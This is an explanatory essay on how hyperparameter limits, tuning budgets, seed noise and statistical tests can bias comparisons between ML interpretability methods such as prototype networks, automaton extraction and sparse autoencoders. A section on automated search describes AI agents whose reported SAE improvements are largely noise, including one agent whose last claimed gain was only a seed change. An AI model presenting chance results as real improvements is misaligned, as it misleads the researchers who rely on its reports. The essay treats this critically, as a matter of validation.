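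A cap is binding if it excludes settings at which the method would have scored better. The cap of 50 is binding for both methods here, but it costs B much more. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the points that each method loses to the cap. If nothing else biases the comparison, the expected gap is

$$D = \Delta + (L_B - L_A)$$

so the tuning term is $T = L_B - L_A$. In the example, $\Delta = 0.80 - 0.95 = -0.15$. The cap costs A 0.073 and B 0.271, which gives $T = 0.199$ and an observed gap of +0.049 in favor of A. A cap that costs both methods the same leaves the gap unchanged, however low the scores. The danger comes from unequal losses, and giving every method the same cap doesn't make the losses equal.

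Some limits are justified by how the method will be used. If a doctor has to read the rules, a limit of 50 may be generous, and A is the better method for her. The paper should then claim that A is better with up to 50 rules. The same limit biases the comparison if it was set only to save computing time and the paper makes a general claim.

### Checking the edge of the range

To test whether a limit is binding, researchers usually check whether the best value lies at or near the edge of the range. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) advises searching further when it does. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* gives the same advice and suggests plotting the score of every trial against each hyperparameter. The check needs only the scores already collected during the search.

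*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) uses a fixed rule to decide when to test higher hyperparameter values. The researchers checked whether the highest value of each hyperparameter raised the best validation score by at least 0.01 in at least 10% of their data splits. If it did, they added higher values and checked again. This rule can stop the search too early when a method improves slowly. If each doubling of a hyperparameter adds 0.008 to the score, the search ends at the first check, although five more doublings would add 0.04.

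A best value at the edge of the range may be there by chance, so it doesn't prove that the limit matters. If five values of a hyperparameter perform equally well, noise will make the highest one look best a fifth of the time. The range may also be too narrow when the best value is in the middle, because the score could dip and then rise again further out. The 2012 guide warns that three values are too few even when the middle one performs best.

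The check also misses any hyperparameter that the researcher held fixed. In the optimiser experiment, $\epsilon$ stayed at its default, so it had no range to inspect. The best learning rate could have been well inside its range and still have been the best only for that value of $\epsilon$.

For size caps, the check often gives the same answer for every method. More latents usually improve an SAE's reconstruction, so every SAE in a comparison tends to do best at the largest size allowed. The check then shows that the cap is binding, but not which method it hurts more. The slope near the cap is more informative. In the example with rules, going from 25 to 50 adds 0.061 to A's score and 0.151 to B's. B is improving about two and a half times as fast, so a researcher should hesitate to declare A the winner. But B could level off just beyond the cap, so the slopes can't show whether the curves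 will cross. To find out, she has to raise the cap, at least for the method that is improving faster.

### What counts as a fair budget

Researchers could try the same number of configurations for each method, give each the same computing time, or tune each until it stops improving. The method that ranks first can depend on which of these they choose.

A budget of the same number of configurations for each method is simple to state and doesn't depend on hardware. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* measures budgets this way. But Dodge and colleagues point out that it isn't fair in any simple sense, because methods have different hyperparameters and one trial may take far longer than another. In their film-review experiment, a trial of the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, and a trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an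 ordinary processor. Ten trials of the network therefore took as long as 250 of logistic regression. Equal numbers also favor an established method with a well-known good range, because the count leaves out the years of experience that went into finding that range.

Giving each method equal computing time is closer to what users care about. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) measures the total time needed to get a good model, including tuning. It also argues that the choice of search procedure can affect the ranking, and prefers Hyperband, which gives many configurations a short run and continues only the promising ones. Hyperband would presumably help a method like B in the first example, which has many bad configurations, as long as they look bad early on. But equal time rewards efficient code. A method with a slow prototype gets fewer trials, so its implementation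 also affects its tuning. *Many Optimizers But Only One Training Path* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the number of passes through the training data, but acknowledges that this ignores differences in the work per step.

Tuning until the score stops improving suits claims about which method is more faithful, since $\Delta$ assumes good settings for both. However, it can take a lot of compute, and someone has to decide what counts as no longer improving. The final scores also don't show how much tuning each method needed, and a method that needs a thousand trials to score half a point higher may be useless to most people.

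The third standard seems right for a general claim that one method is more faithful, but equal time is better for advice on which method to use. If a researcher plots the expected best score against computing time, readers can apply either standard, at least up to the longest time she tried.

A comparison with unequal budgets can still be valid. Dodge and colleagues note that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. A win for the method with the larger budget could be due to the method, the budget or both. A researcher with little computing time can therefore use most of it to tune the baselines. If her own method still wins, unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation.

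### More search inflates the winner's score

Thorough tuning creates its own bias. A validation score is partly luck, so choosing the highest of many scores also selects for good luck. Suppose every configuration of two methods is truly 90% accurate and the researcher measures accuracy on 1,000 strings. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of five configurations of the first method will score about 91.1% on average, and the best of 100 configurations of the second about 92.4%. The second method gets a 1.3-point advantage from luck alone. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) analyses the general problem and shows that no estimator of the best true performance is unbiased in all cases.

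The real effect is often smaller, because configurations tend to make mistakes on the same examples. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured it by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each search, they tried 30 random configurations and chose the best using either separate validation data or the test data. Choosing on the test data raised average test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on an image benchmark and by 0.99 to 1.58 points on a smaller paraphrase-detection benchmark. The ranking of eight models stayed the same on three benchmarks. On the other two, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places.

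Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless as long as researchers tune all the models in the same way. Tuning them differently can reverse the ranking. On the paraphrase benchmark, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.23% to 85.96% when the team tuned both on validation data. If they had tuned only RoBERTa on the test data, it would have won by 87.13% to 86.23%. The experiments gave every model the same number of trials, so they don't show how much a method gains when it gets 100 trials and a competing method gets five.

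Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the settings on one set of data and computing the final scores on a separate set, such as new prompts for a circuit or new strings for an automaton. Lucky choices of settings then don't inflate the final scores, even if one method had far more trials than the other. But the method with more trials still had a better chance of finding good settings, and new data can't correct for that advantage.

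## Tuning and hyperparameter limits in published comparisons

Prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with stored patches, began with ProtoPNet in 2019. Researchers have since published many variants, several more accurate than the original, but have rarely documented how they chose their hyperparameters. A variant's lead over ProtoPNet could therefore come from its new idea or from better tuning. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *This Looks Better than That*.

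### Three prototype networks with the same budget

Willard and colleagues rebuilt ProtoPNet and a successor, Deformable ProtoPNet, in a single framework called ProtoPNeXt. In both models, an existing image network (the backbone) turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, and another layer compares these vectors with prototypes. ProtoPNet measures similarity by Euclidean distance. Deformable ProtoPNet uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and can also split a prototype into several parts whose positions shift from image to image.

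The team tuned three versions: rigid prototypes with Euclidean distance, rigid prototypes with cosine similarity, and deformable prototypes with cosine similarity. Comparing the two rigid versions shows the effect of the similarity measure, and comparing the two cosine versions shows the effect of making the prototypes deformable.

They trained the networks on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, with six backbones. Each version got 288 GPU-hours (12 days) of computing per backbone, with four networks training at once. They chose the settings with a Bayesian search, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next configuration. They scored each configuration on a tenth of the training images, which they had set aside for validation.

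On all six backbones, cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than Euclidean distance. Even the first cosine configuration in each search beat the best Euclidean network, so tuning explains little of this gap within the ranges searched. But the two measures may have needed different ranges. One term in the training objective pulls image patches towards the prototypes, and every search sampled its weight from the same distribution, even though Euclidean distance has no upper limit, unlike cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1.

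When an earlier paper changed the similarity measure and something else together, the other change may have been credited with gains that came from the similarity measure. Willard and colleagues attribute a large part of the lead of two variants, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, to cosine similarity.

### What the accuracy figures support

Willard and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity and systematic tuning are enough to give the original ProtoPNet the best accuracy reported for a prototype network on these images. The table shows test accuracy in percent. Each tuned version has two figures, one for the network that did best on the validation images and one for the network that did best on the test images.

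| Backbone | ProtoPNet, earlier result | Deformable ProtoPNet, earlier result | Rigid with cosine, tuned (validation / test) | Deformable with cosine, tuned (validation / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.5 / 77.6 | 75.4 / 77.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 80.7 / 80.9 | 79.1 / 79.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 74.4 / 75.3 | 73.6 / 75.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 / 87.0 | 85.5 / 86.8 |
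| VGG-16 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 74.2 / 74.7 | 74.4 / 75.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 74.1 / 74.9 | 74.0 / 75.9 |

The tuned ProtoPNet's record accuracy, 87.0% on ResNet-50, comes from a network the team picked by its test accuracy. They say this makes the result comparable to earlier work that had no separate validation images. The network they picked on validation images scored 86.4%, the same as the earlier result for Deformable ProtoPNet. This is good evidence that a tuned ProtoPNet can match the best variant on this backbone, but the evidence that it beats the variant depends on choosing by test score.

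The results for the other backbones are harder to interpret because the paper's tables disagree. The summary table swaps the DenseNet and VGG results relative to three other tables, which the table above follows. In the summary table, the tuned rigid networks are never more than 1.5 points behind Deformable ProtoPNet when chosen on test images. If the other three tables are right, the rigid networks clearly outperform it on DenseNet-161 but trail it by 4.2 points on VGG-16 and 5.9 on VGG-19, where they also fall short of the earlier ProtoPNet result. The claim that tuning and cosine similarity are sufficient would then hold for only some backbones.

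Deformable prototypes made little difference within the framework. The rigid version led by about half a point on average when the team chose networks on validation images, and by 0.1 points when they chose on test images. But Willard and colleagues warn that the equal search budget may have been too small for the deformable version, which has four hyperparameters beyond the nine both versions share and took longer to reach its best results. The rigid cosine version stopped improving within 100 of its 288 GPU-hours on every backbone, so its budget was probably ample.

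A second experiment, on photographs of dogs, gives more reason to suspect this. With half the search budget, the deformable version reached 81.8% on DenseNet-161 and 74.3% on VGG-19, about four points below the 86.5% and 77.9% reported earlier for Deformable ProtoPNet on the same backbones. The shorter search may explain the drop, but so may the code, because the team replaced the original's custom interpolation step with a standard one followed by rescaling. With two possible causes, the dog results are weak evidence about the idea of deformable prototypes itself.

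### Tuning towards interpretability

Because users want more than accuracy from a prototype network, Willard and colleagues also gave each network a prototype score, the average of three measures between 0 and 1. Consistency measures how often a prototype responds to the same part of the bird, and stability measures how little its response changes when noise is added to the image. Sparsity is higher when a network has fewer prototypes. For prototypes that cover a single cell of the grid, it equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes, so a network with 200 classes and 253 prototypes has a sparsity of 0.79.

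They then repeated the searches, this time maximizing the product of accuracy and prototype score. For rigid prototypes on ResNet-50, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.2%. Across six combinations of backbone and prototype type, the score rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points, and accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points.

Two networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy can differ by 14 points in measured interpretability because their hyperparameters were tuned for different goals. Suppose a researcher tunes her own method for both accuracy and prototype score, then compares it with a baseline that its inventors tuned for accuracy alone. Her method could look far more interpretable even if the two designs were equally good. Giving both methods the same number of GPU-hours would not fix this, because they would still be tuned for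 different goals.

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) later used what appears to be the same tuning procedure to compare ways of removing unwanted prototypes from a trained network, such as those that respond to a colored square instead of a bird. For each of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, they tuned one network for 72 GPU-hours and used it as the common starting point, so no removal method could gain from a better-tuned original. This was a quarter of the budget in the ProtoPNeXt study. Judging by that study's bird results, 72 hours is plenty for a rigid cosine network on two of the six backbones and might be slightly short on the other four.

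### Limits on the rivals of L\*

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss and colleagues compared their L\* extraction with quantization (an older method), clustering, and a version of L\* that looks for counterexamples by random sampling. The limits applied to these competing methods in different ways.

For clustering, they tried various values of $k$, the number of groups, up to 100, on two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. L\* extracted automata that handled brackets nested up to eight deep. The best automata from clustering only roughly resembled the correct automaton up to depth three, and also accepted some unbalanced strings.

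A limit of 100 clusters may be too low for this task, even though the automaton itself is small. An automaton that handles brackets up to depth $d$ needs $d + 2$ states, one for each depth from 0 to $d$ and one for rejected strings, so depth eight requires ten. But clustering groups hidden vectors by distance, and a network may store the same depth in several places. If the vector also depended strongly on which of the 28 symbols was read last, a clean division could need up to 280 clusters. Weiss and colleagues noted that $k$ can greatly affect the result, especially when it is too small. They gave no scores for individual values of $k$, so readers can't check whether clustering was still improving at 100.

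The cap is even harder to judge on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. Clustering returned an automaton that rejected every string. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L\* did find strings that the network misclassified, such as "25.net", which is useful in itself. Neither method described the network, though clustering with several hundred groups might have. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could describe it.

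For two other networks, L\* produced automata with 118 and 441 states, which a method limited to 100 states could not return. Each automaton agreed with its network on every training string. Weiss and colleagues reported no clustering results for these networks, so the cap did not bias any comparison on them, but anyone who extends the comparison to them should raise the cap first.

Weiss and colleagues mentioned no time limit for clustering, but they did limit quantization, which splits the range of each hidden value into equal intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a possible state. The main text gives the limit as 1,000 seconds and the appendix as 50, while L\* was allowed 30 seconds on the same networks. Quantization never finished, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

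This time limit did constrain the results, but a longer one would hardly have helped. Even with only two intervals per hidden value, the smallest networks have $2^{50}$ possible states. A program that explores 60 states a second would need about 600,000 years to visit them all. A real network reaches only some of these states, but a few extra hours would make a difference only if it reached a tiny fraction of them.

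Random sampling and Weiss and colleagues' search each had 400 seconds to find counterexamples. On one of the bracket networks, random sampling found three, which took 1.5, 57.5 and 231.5 seconds, while Weiss and colleagues' search found nine in under 50 seconds in total. L\* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. The sampler's times grew so quickly that doubling the limit would probably have added at most one level.

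L\* also had a setting, the number of dimensions it splits at the first refinement, which Weiss and colleagues kept at ten throughout. On one of 54 networks trained on random languages, L\* stopped too early and returned two states instead of the target's five. Weiss and colleagues suggested a higher value for such cases. Their claim that L\* needed no tuning is therefore fair for most of their networks, and where it fails, the lack of tuning made L\*'s results worse, not those of its rivals.

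The limits therefore don't cast doubt on the wins over quantization and random sampling. The win over clustering is less certain, since it rests on three networks, a simple implementation and an unexplained cap. This comparison matters most for later work because Dave and colleagues came to prefer clustering.

### What it takes to match two sparse autoencoders

No single score determines which SAE is better, so researchers usually hold some quantities fixed and compare the rest. They typically fix the number of latents (the width), the average number active at once (L0) and the amount of training data.

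Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, show why these need to match. They trained SAEs on activations from GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, on a scale where 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active at a time, it is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

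With 32,768 latents and 32 active, the formula gives an error of 0.475. Doubling the active latents to 64 reduces it to 0.431, and doubling the width instead reduces it to 0.445. An SAE with twice as many active latents as the one it is compared with would therefore have about 9% lower error, even if their designs were equally good.

L0 is easier to match in some SAE designs than in others. Gao and colleagues proposed the TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose L0 directly. In an older design, L0 depends on the strength of a sparsity penalty, which researchers have to tune by trial and error to get the L0 they want. Gao and colleagues could not get an exact L0 with the older designs, so they estimated the error at the target L0 by interpolating between trained SAEs.

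Matching SAEs by width can also be misleading, because some latents stop activating, or "die", during training. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% died without countermeasures. When they changed how the weights were initialized and gave dead latents a training signal, only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents. If only one method in a comparison uses these countermeasures, SAEs of equal width may have very different numbers of working latents.

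Training every SAE on the same amount of data causes a similar problem when a comparison covers several widths. For GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to finish training grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, so an SAE that is 16 times wider needs about five times as many tokens. A fixed token limit that is enough for a narrow SAE can therefore stop a wide one early, which hurts methods that do best at large widths more than others. The learning rate also needs to change with width. The largest rate at which training still worked was inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so the limit for the wider SAE in this example would be a quarter of the limit for the narrow one.

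Researchers sometimes compare methods trained on different amounts of data because retraining large baselines would cost too much. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method, BeFOND, with SAEs that another team had already trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. At a width of about 524,000 latents, BeFOND trained on about 6 million tokens matched the existing SAEs, which had been trained on 8 billion, on a test of how well single latents detect concepts.

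The thousandfold difference in training tokens favors the baseline SAEs, so a lack of training data can't explain why they failed to stay ahead. But BeFOND has no encoder and works out each set of latents by repeated updates, which presumably takes more computation per token, so its saving in total computation is smaller than its saving in tokens. The downloaded SAEs also date from 2024, a year before the benchmark that Vafaii and colleagues used, so the SAEs' makers can hardly have tuned them for its scores.

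### SynthSAEBench

Synthetic data makes it cheap to train every competitor from scratch, and it comes with an answer key. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created a substitute for a language model's activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To generate an activation, the program decides which features are present, gives each one a strength $c_i$ and adds up the directions $d_i$ with a constant vector $b$:

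$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

On average, 34 features are present at once. There are far more features than dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap a little, as researchers believe they do in real models. The features also depend on each other. Most belong to trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is (as "golden retriever" implies "dog"), and at most one of a parent's children can be present at a time.

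Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used five seeds for each value. For the two types whose L0 depends on a penalty, a controller adjusted the penalty during training until L0 reached its target. They measured how well each SAE reconstructed its inputs, how similar its learned directions were to the true ones, and how well each latent detected the feature it matched best. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

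The ranking depended on the measure. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed badly but recovered features best, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set must each reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts.

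However, the Matryoshka SAEs got much worse at low L0, where few latents may be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many latents had died at these settings, and they suspected a standard part of the training code rather than the Matryoshka design. The code revives dead latents by training them on the SAE's reconstruction error. A dead latent among the first 128 should be trained on the error left by those 128 latents, but the standard code uses the full SAE's error, which is much smaller.

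Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a version that gives each group of latents its own target. It reduced the number of dead latents and improved the scores, most of all at low L0, which shows that the training procedure caused part of the drop. Because some dead latents remained, the experiment doesn't show whether the design causes the rest. They say only that the drop "seems to be" due to dead latents. Even so, a researcher who had used the standard code as a baseline would have reported a weakness that changing the training loss partly removes.

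This repair also shows how hard it is to tune five methods equally. The Matryoshka SAEs got a custom fix, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted several settings of another type, JumpReLU, to suit the synthetic data. All five types shared one learning rate, 0.0003. If the best rate varies between designs, as it does between widths, sharing one rate favors some designs over others. The Matryoshka SAEs still led in feature recovery after most changes to the synthetic data, including deeper feature hierarchies and stronger correlations. The main exception was when the strength of each feature varied widely, in which case the oldest type of SAE, which uses a simple sparsity penalty, learned the most accurate directions.

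### SAE latents against ordinary probes

Comparing SAEs only with each other can't show whether any of them is worth using. That requires a non-SAE baseline, and the answer depends on how strong the baseline is.

Gao and colleagues compared latents with the best single entry of the model's own activation vector, which is a weak baseline because a model can spread a concept over hundreds of entries. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, they found the single latent that predicted the answer best. TopK latents beat those of an older design, and both beat the baseline. Searching 32,768 latents is also more likely to produce a high score by chance than searching 768 entries, unless the researcher scores the chosen latent on separate examples.

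A logistic-regression probe is a stronger baseline. It learns a weight for each entry of the activation vector from labelled examples and takes very little compute to train. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, found that SAEs underperformed such probes on language models. An SAE could therefore outperform every other SAE in a comparison and still detect concepts less well than a probe.

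Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced the gap on their synthetic data, where wrong labels or an unsuitable model can't explain it, and they describe it as a genuine limitation of current SAE designs. Logistic probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

Some of the gap between the probes and the SAE latents may come from tuning. For each feature, 499 thresholds were tried on the probe's output, and the one with the highest F1 score on validation data was kept. The SAE latents' thresholds were not tuned, and a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. Weak accidental activations would therefore count as false positives that a tuned threshold could have removed. The two averages also cover different features, since the probes were for the 4,096 most common ones and the SAE average was over whichever features the latents matched. Tuning a threshold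 for each latent and scoring both methods on the same features would show how much of the gap remains.

The probes also learn from labels, an advantage that tuning cannot give an SAE. The comparison is fair for someone who has labelled examples and wants to detect a known concept, but less informative for someone who wants to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label.

### Automated search for better SAEs

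Some researchers now let AI agents look for better SAEs. An agent changes the training code, trains an SAE and keeps the change if the score goes up. On SynthSAEBench, one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a modern GPU, so an agent could test 500 variants in less than a week.

Many of the improvements an agent finds by testing 500 variants of a design may be noise. Suppose none of the variants is any better than the original, and the F1 score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.005. If this variation is roughly normal, the best variant will score about 0.015 above the true average, which could look like a real discovery on a benchmark where designs differ by a few hundredths. An agent that builds each change on the last winner can report a steady series of such gains. Noisier benchmarks make the problem worse, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the standard tests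 on real language models vary a lot between runs.

In a forum discussion of one automated search for better SAEs, a commenter suspected that many claimed gains from automated research are noise, since an AI can try far more ideas than a person. The commenter's team had earlier worked on automated probe design and found that a large early improvement came from selecting results that were good by chance. They could tell because they had kept a separate set of data for their main results. The commenter also mentioned another project in which an agent's last recorded improvement was a change of random seed.

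The researcher who ran the SAE search agreed that much of its output was probably noise. But he thought the method was worthwhile even if only one result in ten contained a real insight, and he advised validating any gain properly before assuming it would carry over to SAEs on real language models. This is reasonable if the agent's output is a list of ideas to test, but it would be a poor defence of a paper that reported the agent's best score as evidence of a better method.

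Checking a winning variant takes much less computing than finding it. In the example above, if the variant and the original were each run with five new seeds, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a false gain of 0.015 would almost certainly vanish. These runs would take about three hours of computing.

Rerunning with new seeds doesn't correct for unequal tuning. Over 500 attempts, the agent may have found a better learning rate or a longer warm-up that would have helped the original design just as much. To check, the researcher could have the same agent spend another week improving the original design without using the new idea.

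## What replication can rule out

A replication can expose an error only if it changes something the error depends on. For example, repeating a comparison with new seeds won't reveal a bug in a library's DeepLIFT code, because every run uses the same code. The table shows which terms of the observed gap each common kind of replication varies.

| What changes | Terms that vary | What usually stays the same |
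|---|---|---|
| Seed used for scoring | Part of $\varepsilon$ | Trained models, code, settings, data |
| Seed used for training | The rest of $\varepsilon$ | Code, settings, data |
| Dataset | $M$ and $\varepsilon$ | Code, metric, limits on the settings |
| Implementation | $C$ and $I$ | Published description, metric |

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Scores for SAEs are partly random even when the SAE itself doesn't change, because the scoring code trains small classifiers and samples examples or latents at random. Chanin measured this noise in an audit of SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs. The audit covers six of its evaluations:

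- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect an attribute of a text, such as its language.
- The sae-probes evaluation does the same with many more datasets.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers suffer less.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether removing latents can take a bias out of a classifier trained on biased data.
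- Autointerp has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description when the latent will be active.
- RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and leave other facts alone.

Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different seeds on one published SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, then did the same for three other SAEs. Each SAE stayed the same across its five runs, so any spread in its scores was noise from the evaluation.

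A researcher can use the spread to judge how far apart two SAEs must score before the difference is unlikely to be noise. Suppose two SAEs are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the runs are independent, the difference between two scores has a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is known and the noise is normally distributed, the difference would stay within $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$ in 95% of comparisons.

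But $\sigma$ is unknown, and an estimate $s$ from only five runs is rough. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is therefore

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the mean score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021, giving a threshold of 0.083. A competing SAE would have to score about 0.177, almost twice the mean, for a single run of each to show that it was better. For sae-probes accuracy with five latents, the mean was 0.800 and the threshold was only 0.008.

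A gap below the threshold doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good. If the true difference were exactly as large as the threshold, the gap measured from a single run of each would still fall below it about half the time.

Averaging more runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, it is

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This comes to about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five, or 0.048 and 0.031 for the TPP score. (The audit's text gives about $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from its own formula.)

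The formulas assume that the two SAEs' runs are independent. If a researcher scores both SAEs on the same random examples, some of the noise probably affects both equally and cancels out. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.75, for example, the threshold would be half as high. Sharing seeds is therefore an easy way to make a comparison more sensitive, although the researcher then has to estimate the noise from the differences between paired scores.

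### Training the SAEs again

Rerunning the scoring with new seeds can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another. Showing that one design is better also requires new training runs, because training the same design twice can produce different SAEs.

To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE whose training code randomly drew the sizes of its nested groups of latents at every step. The variants differed only in how many sizes the code drew, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, producing 12 SAEs that each took about three hours on a modern GPU. The analysis used scores from nine points in each training run.

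For each of 34 metrics, he split the variation in the scores into three parts: differences between the variants' averages ($V_{\text{variant}}$), differences between training seeds of the same variant ($V_{\text{seed}}$), and fluctuation during a single training run ($V_{\text{snap}}$). The share due to the variants is

$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snap}}}$$

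In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. Four were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the proportion of latents that are alive. The other three were RAVEL's "disentangle" score and two versions of sae-probes.

On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. This is what noise would produce. If all four variants were equally likely to win, three seeds would give three different winners with probability $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{4} = \frac{3}{8}$, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin therefore treats the nine cases as an illustration, not as separate evidence. Still, on these metrics, a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that did not come first with either of the other seeds.

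Winners can change even when scoring noise is low. The sae-probes score with 16 latents barely changed when the same SAE was scored again, yet it was one of the nine metrics with three different winners. For sparse probing with one latent, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation and the choice of variant for 5%.

The metrics may not be to blame, because the four Matryoshka variants may be almost equally good at what the metrics measure. The metrics agreed more when the SAEs were less alike. In a second set of four SAEs, which covered two designs and two levels of sparsity, the average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. But a paper that proposes a small change to an existing design is usually comparing SAEs as similar as the Matryoshka variants, so it needs several training runs per design.

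All three seeds gave the same winner on TPP with 500 latents removed, so the result was probably not luck. But that score fell as training went on, which means a barely trained SAE would score higher than a finished one, so the agreement doesn't show that the winner was the better SAE.

### New datasets and the sign test

A method may win on one dataset because of something peculiar to that dataset or to the network trained on it. Repeating the comparison on other datasets, each with its own network, tests this.

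The sign test is the simplest way to judge the results when there are two methods. It counts on how many datasets each method wins and ignores by how much. If neither method were better, each would be equally likely to win on any dataset, as in a coin toss. The chance that the same method would win on all ten of ten datasets is then

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.002$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that either method could have won every time. Nine wins out of ten give a p-value of 0.02, and eight give 0.11, which is weak evidence.

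The test assumes the datasets are independent, so ten samples of the same film reviews would count as roughly one dataset. The test also doesn't identify what caused the wins. If a bug lowers one method's score on every dataset, the other method will win ten times out of ten, and the p-value of 0.002 will be correct because the result isn't due to chance.

Researchers comparing more than two methods could test each pair separately, but five methods make ten pairs. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 40%. Demšar (2006) reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that many based their conclusions on pairwise tests like these, although tests for multiple comparisons had long existed.

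One of these is the Friedman test. It ranks the methods on each dataset, from 1 for the best to $k$ for the worst, and adds up each method's ranks over all $N$ datasets. If no method is better than another, these rank sums $R_j$ should be similar. The test statistic grows as they move apart:

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12}{N k (k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - 3N(k+1)$$

For five methods, a value above about 9.5 is significant at the 5% level. A significant result means only that some methods rank differently from others, so the researcher needs a follow-up test to find out which ones differ.

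### Five rule extractors on fifteen datasets

The result of a Friedman test depends on what the researcher treats as a repeat. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) compared five ways of extracting rules from neural networks. They trained networks on 15 public datasets, applied all five methods to one network per dataset, and scored the rules on eight metrics. Four measure how well the rules work: fidelity to the network, accuracy, the share of inputs covered, and robustness to small changes in the input. The other four are the number of rules, their average length, how much they overlap, and how many of the possible classes they predict.

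Vilone and Longo found no overall winner. They ran a separate Friedman test on each dataset, with the eight metrics as the repeats, and only one of the 15 tests gave a p-value below 0.05. With 15 independent tests, at least one such result would appear by chance about 54% of the time. They also pooled all the datasets and reported a statistic of −1414 with a p-value of 1. That figure must be a mistake, because a Friedman statistic can't be negative.

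With metrics as the repeats, the test checks whether one method is better on every metric, not whether a ranking on one metric holds up on new data. The fidelity ranking held up very well across datasets, with the method C4.5Rule-PANE scoring highest on all 15. A Friedman test on the published fidelity scores, with datasets as the repeats, gives a statistic of about 42, far above the 9.5 needed for significance.

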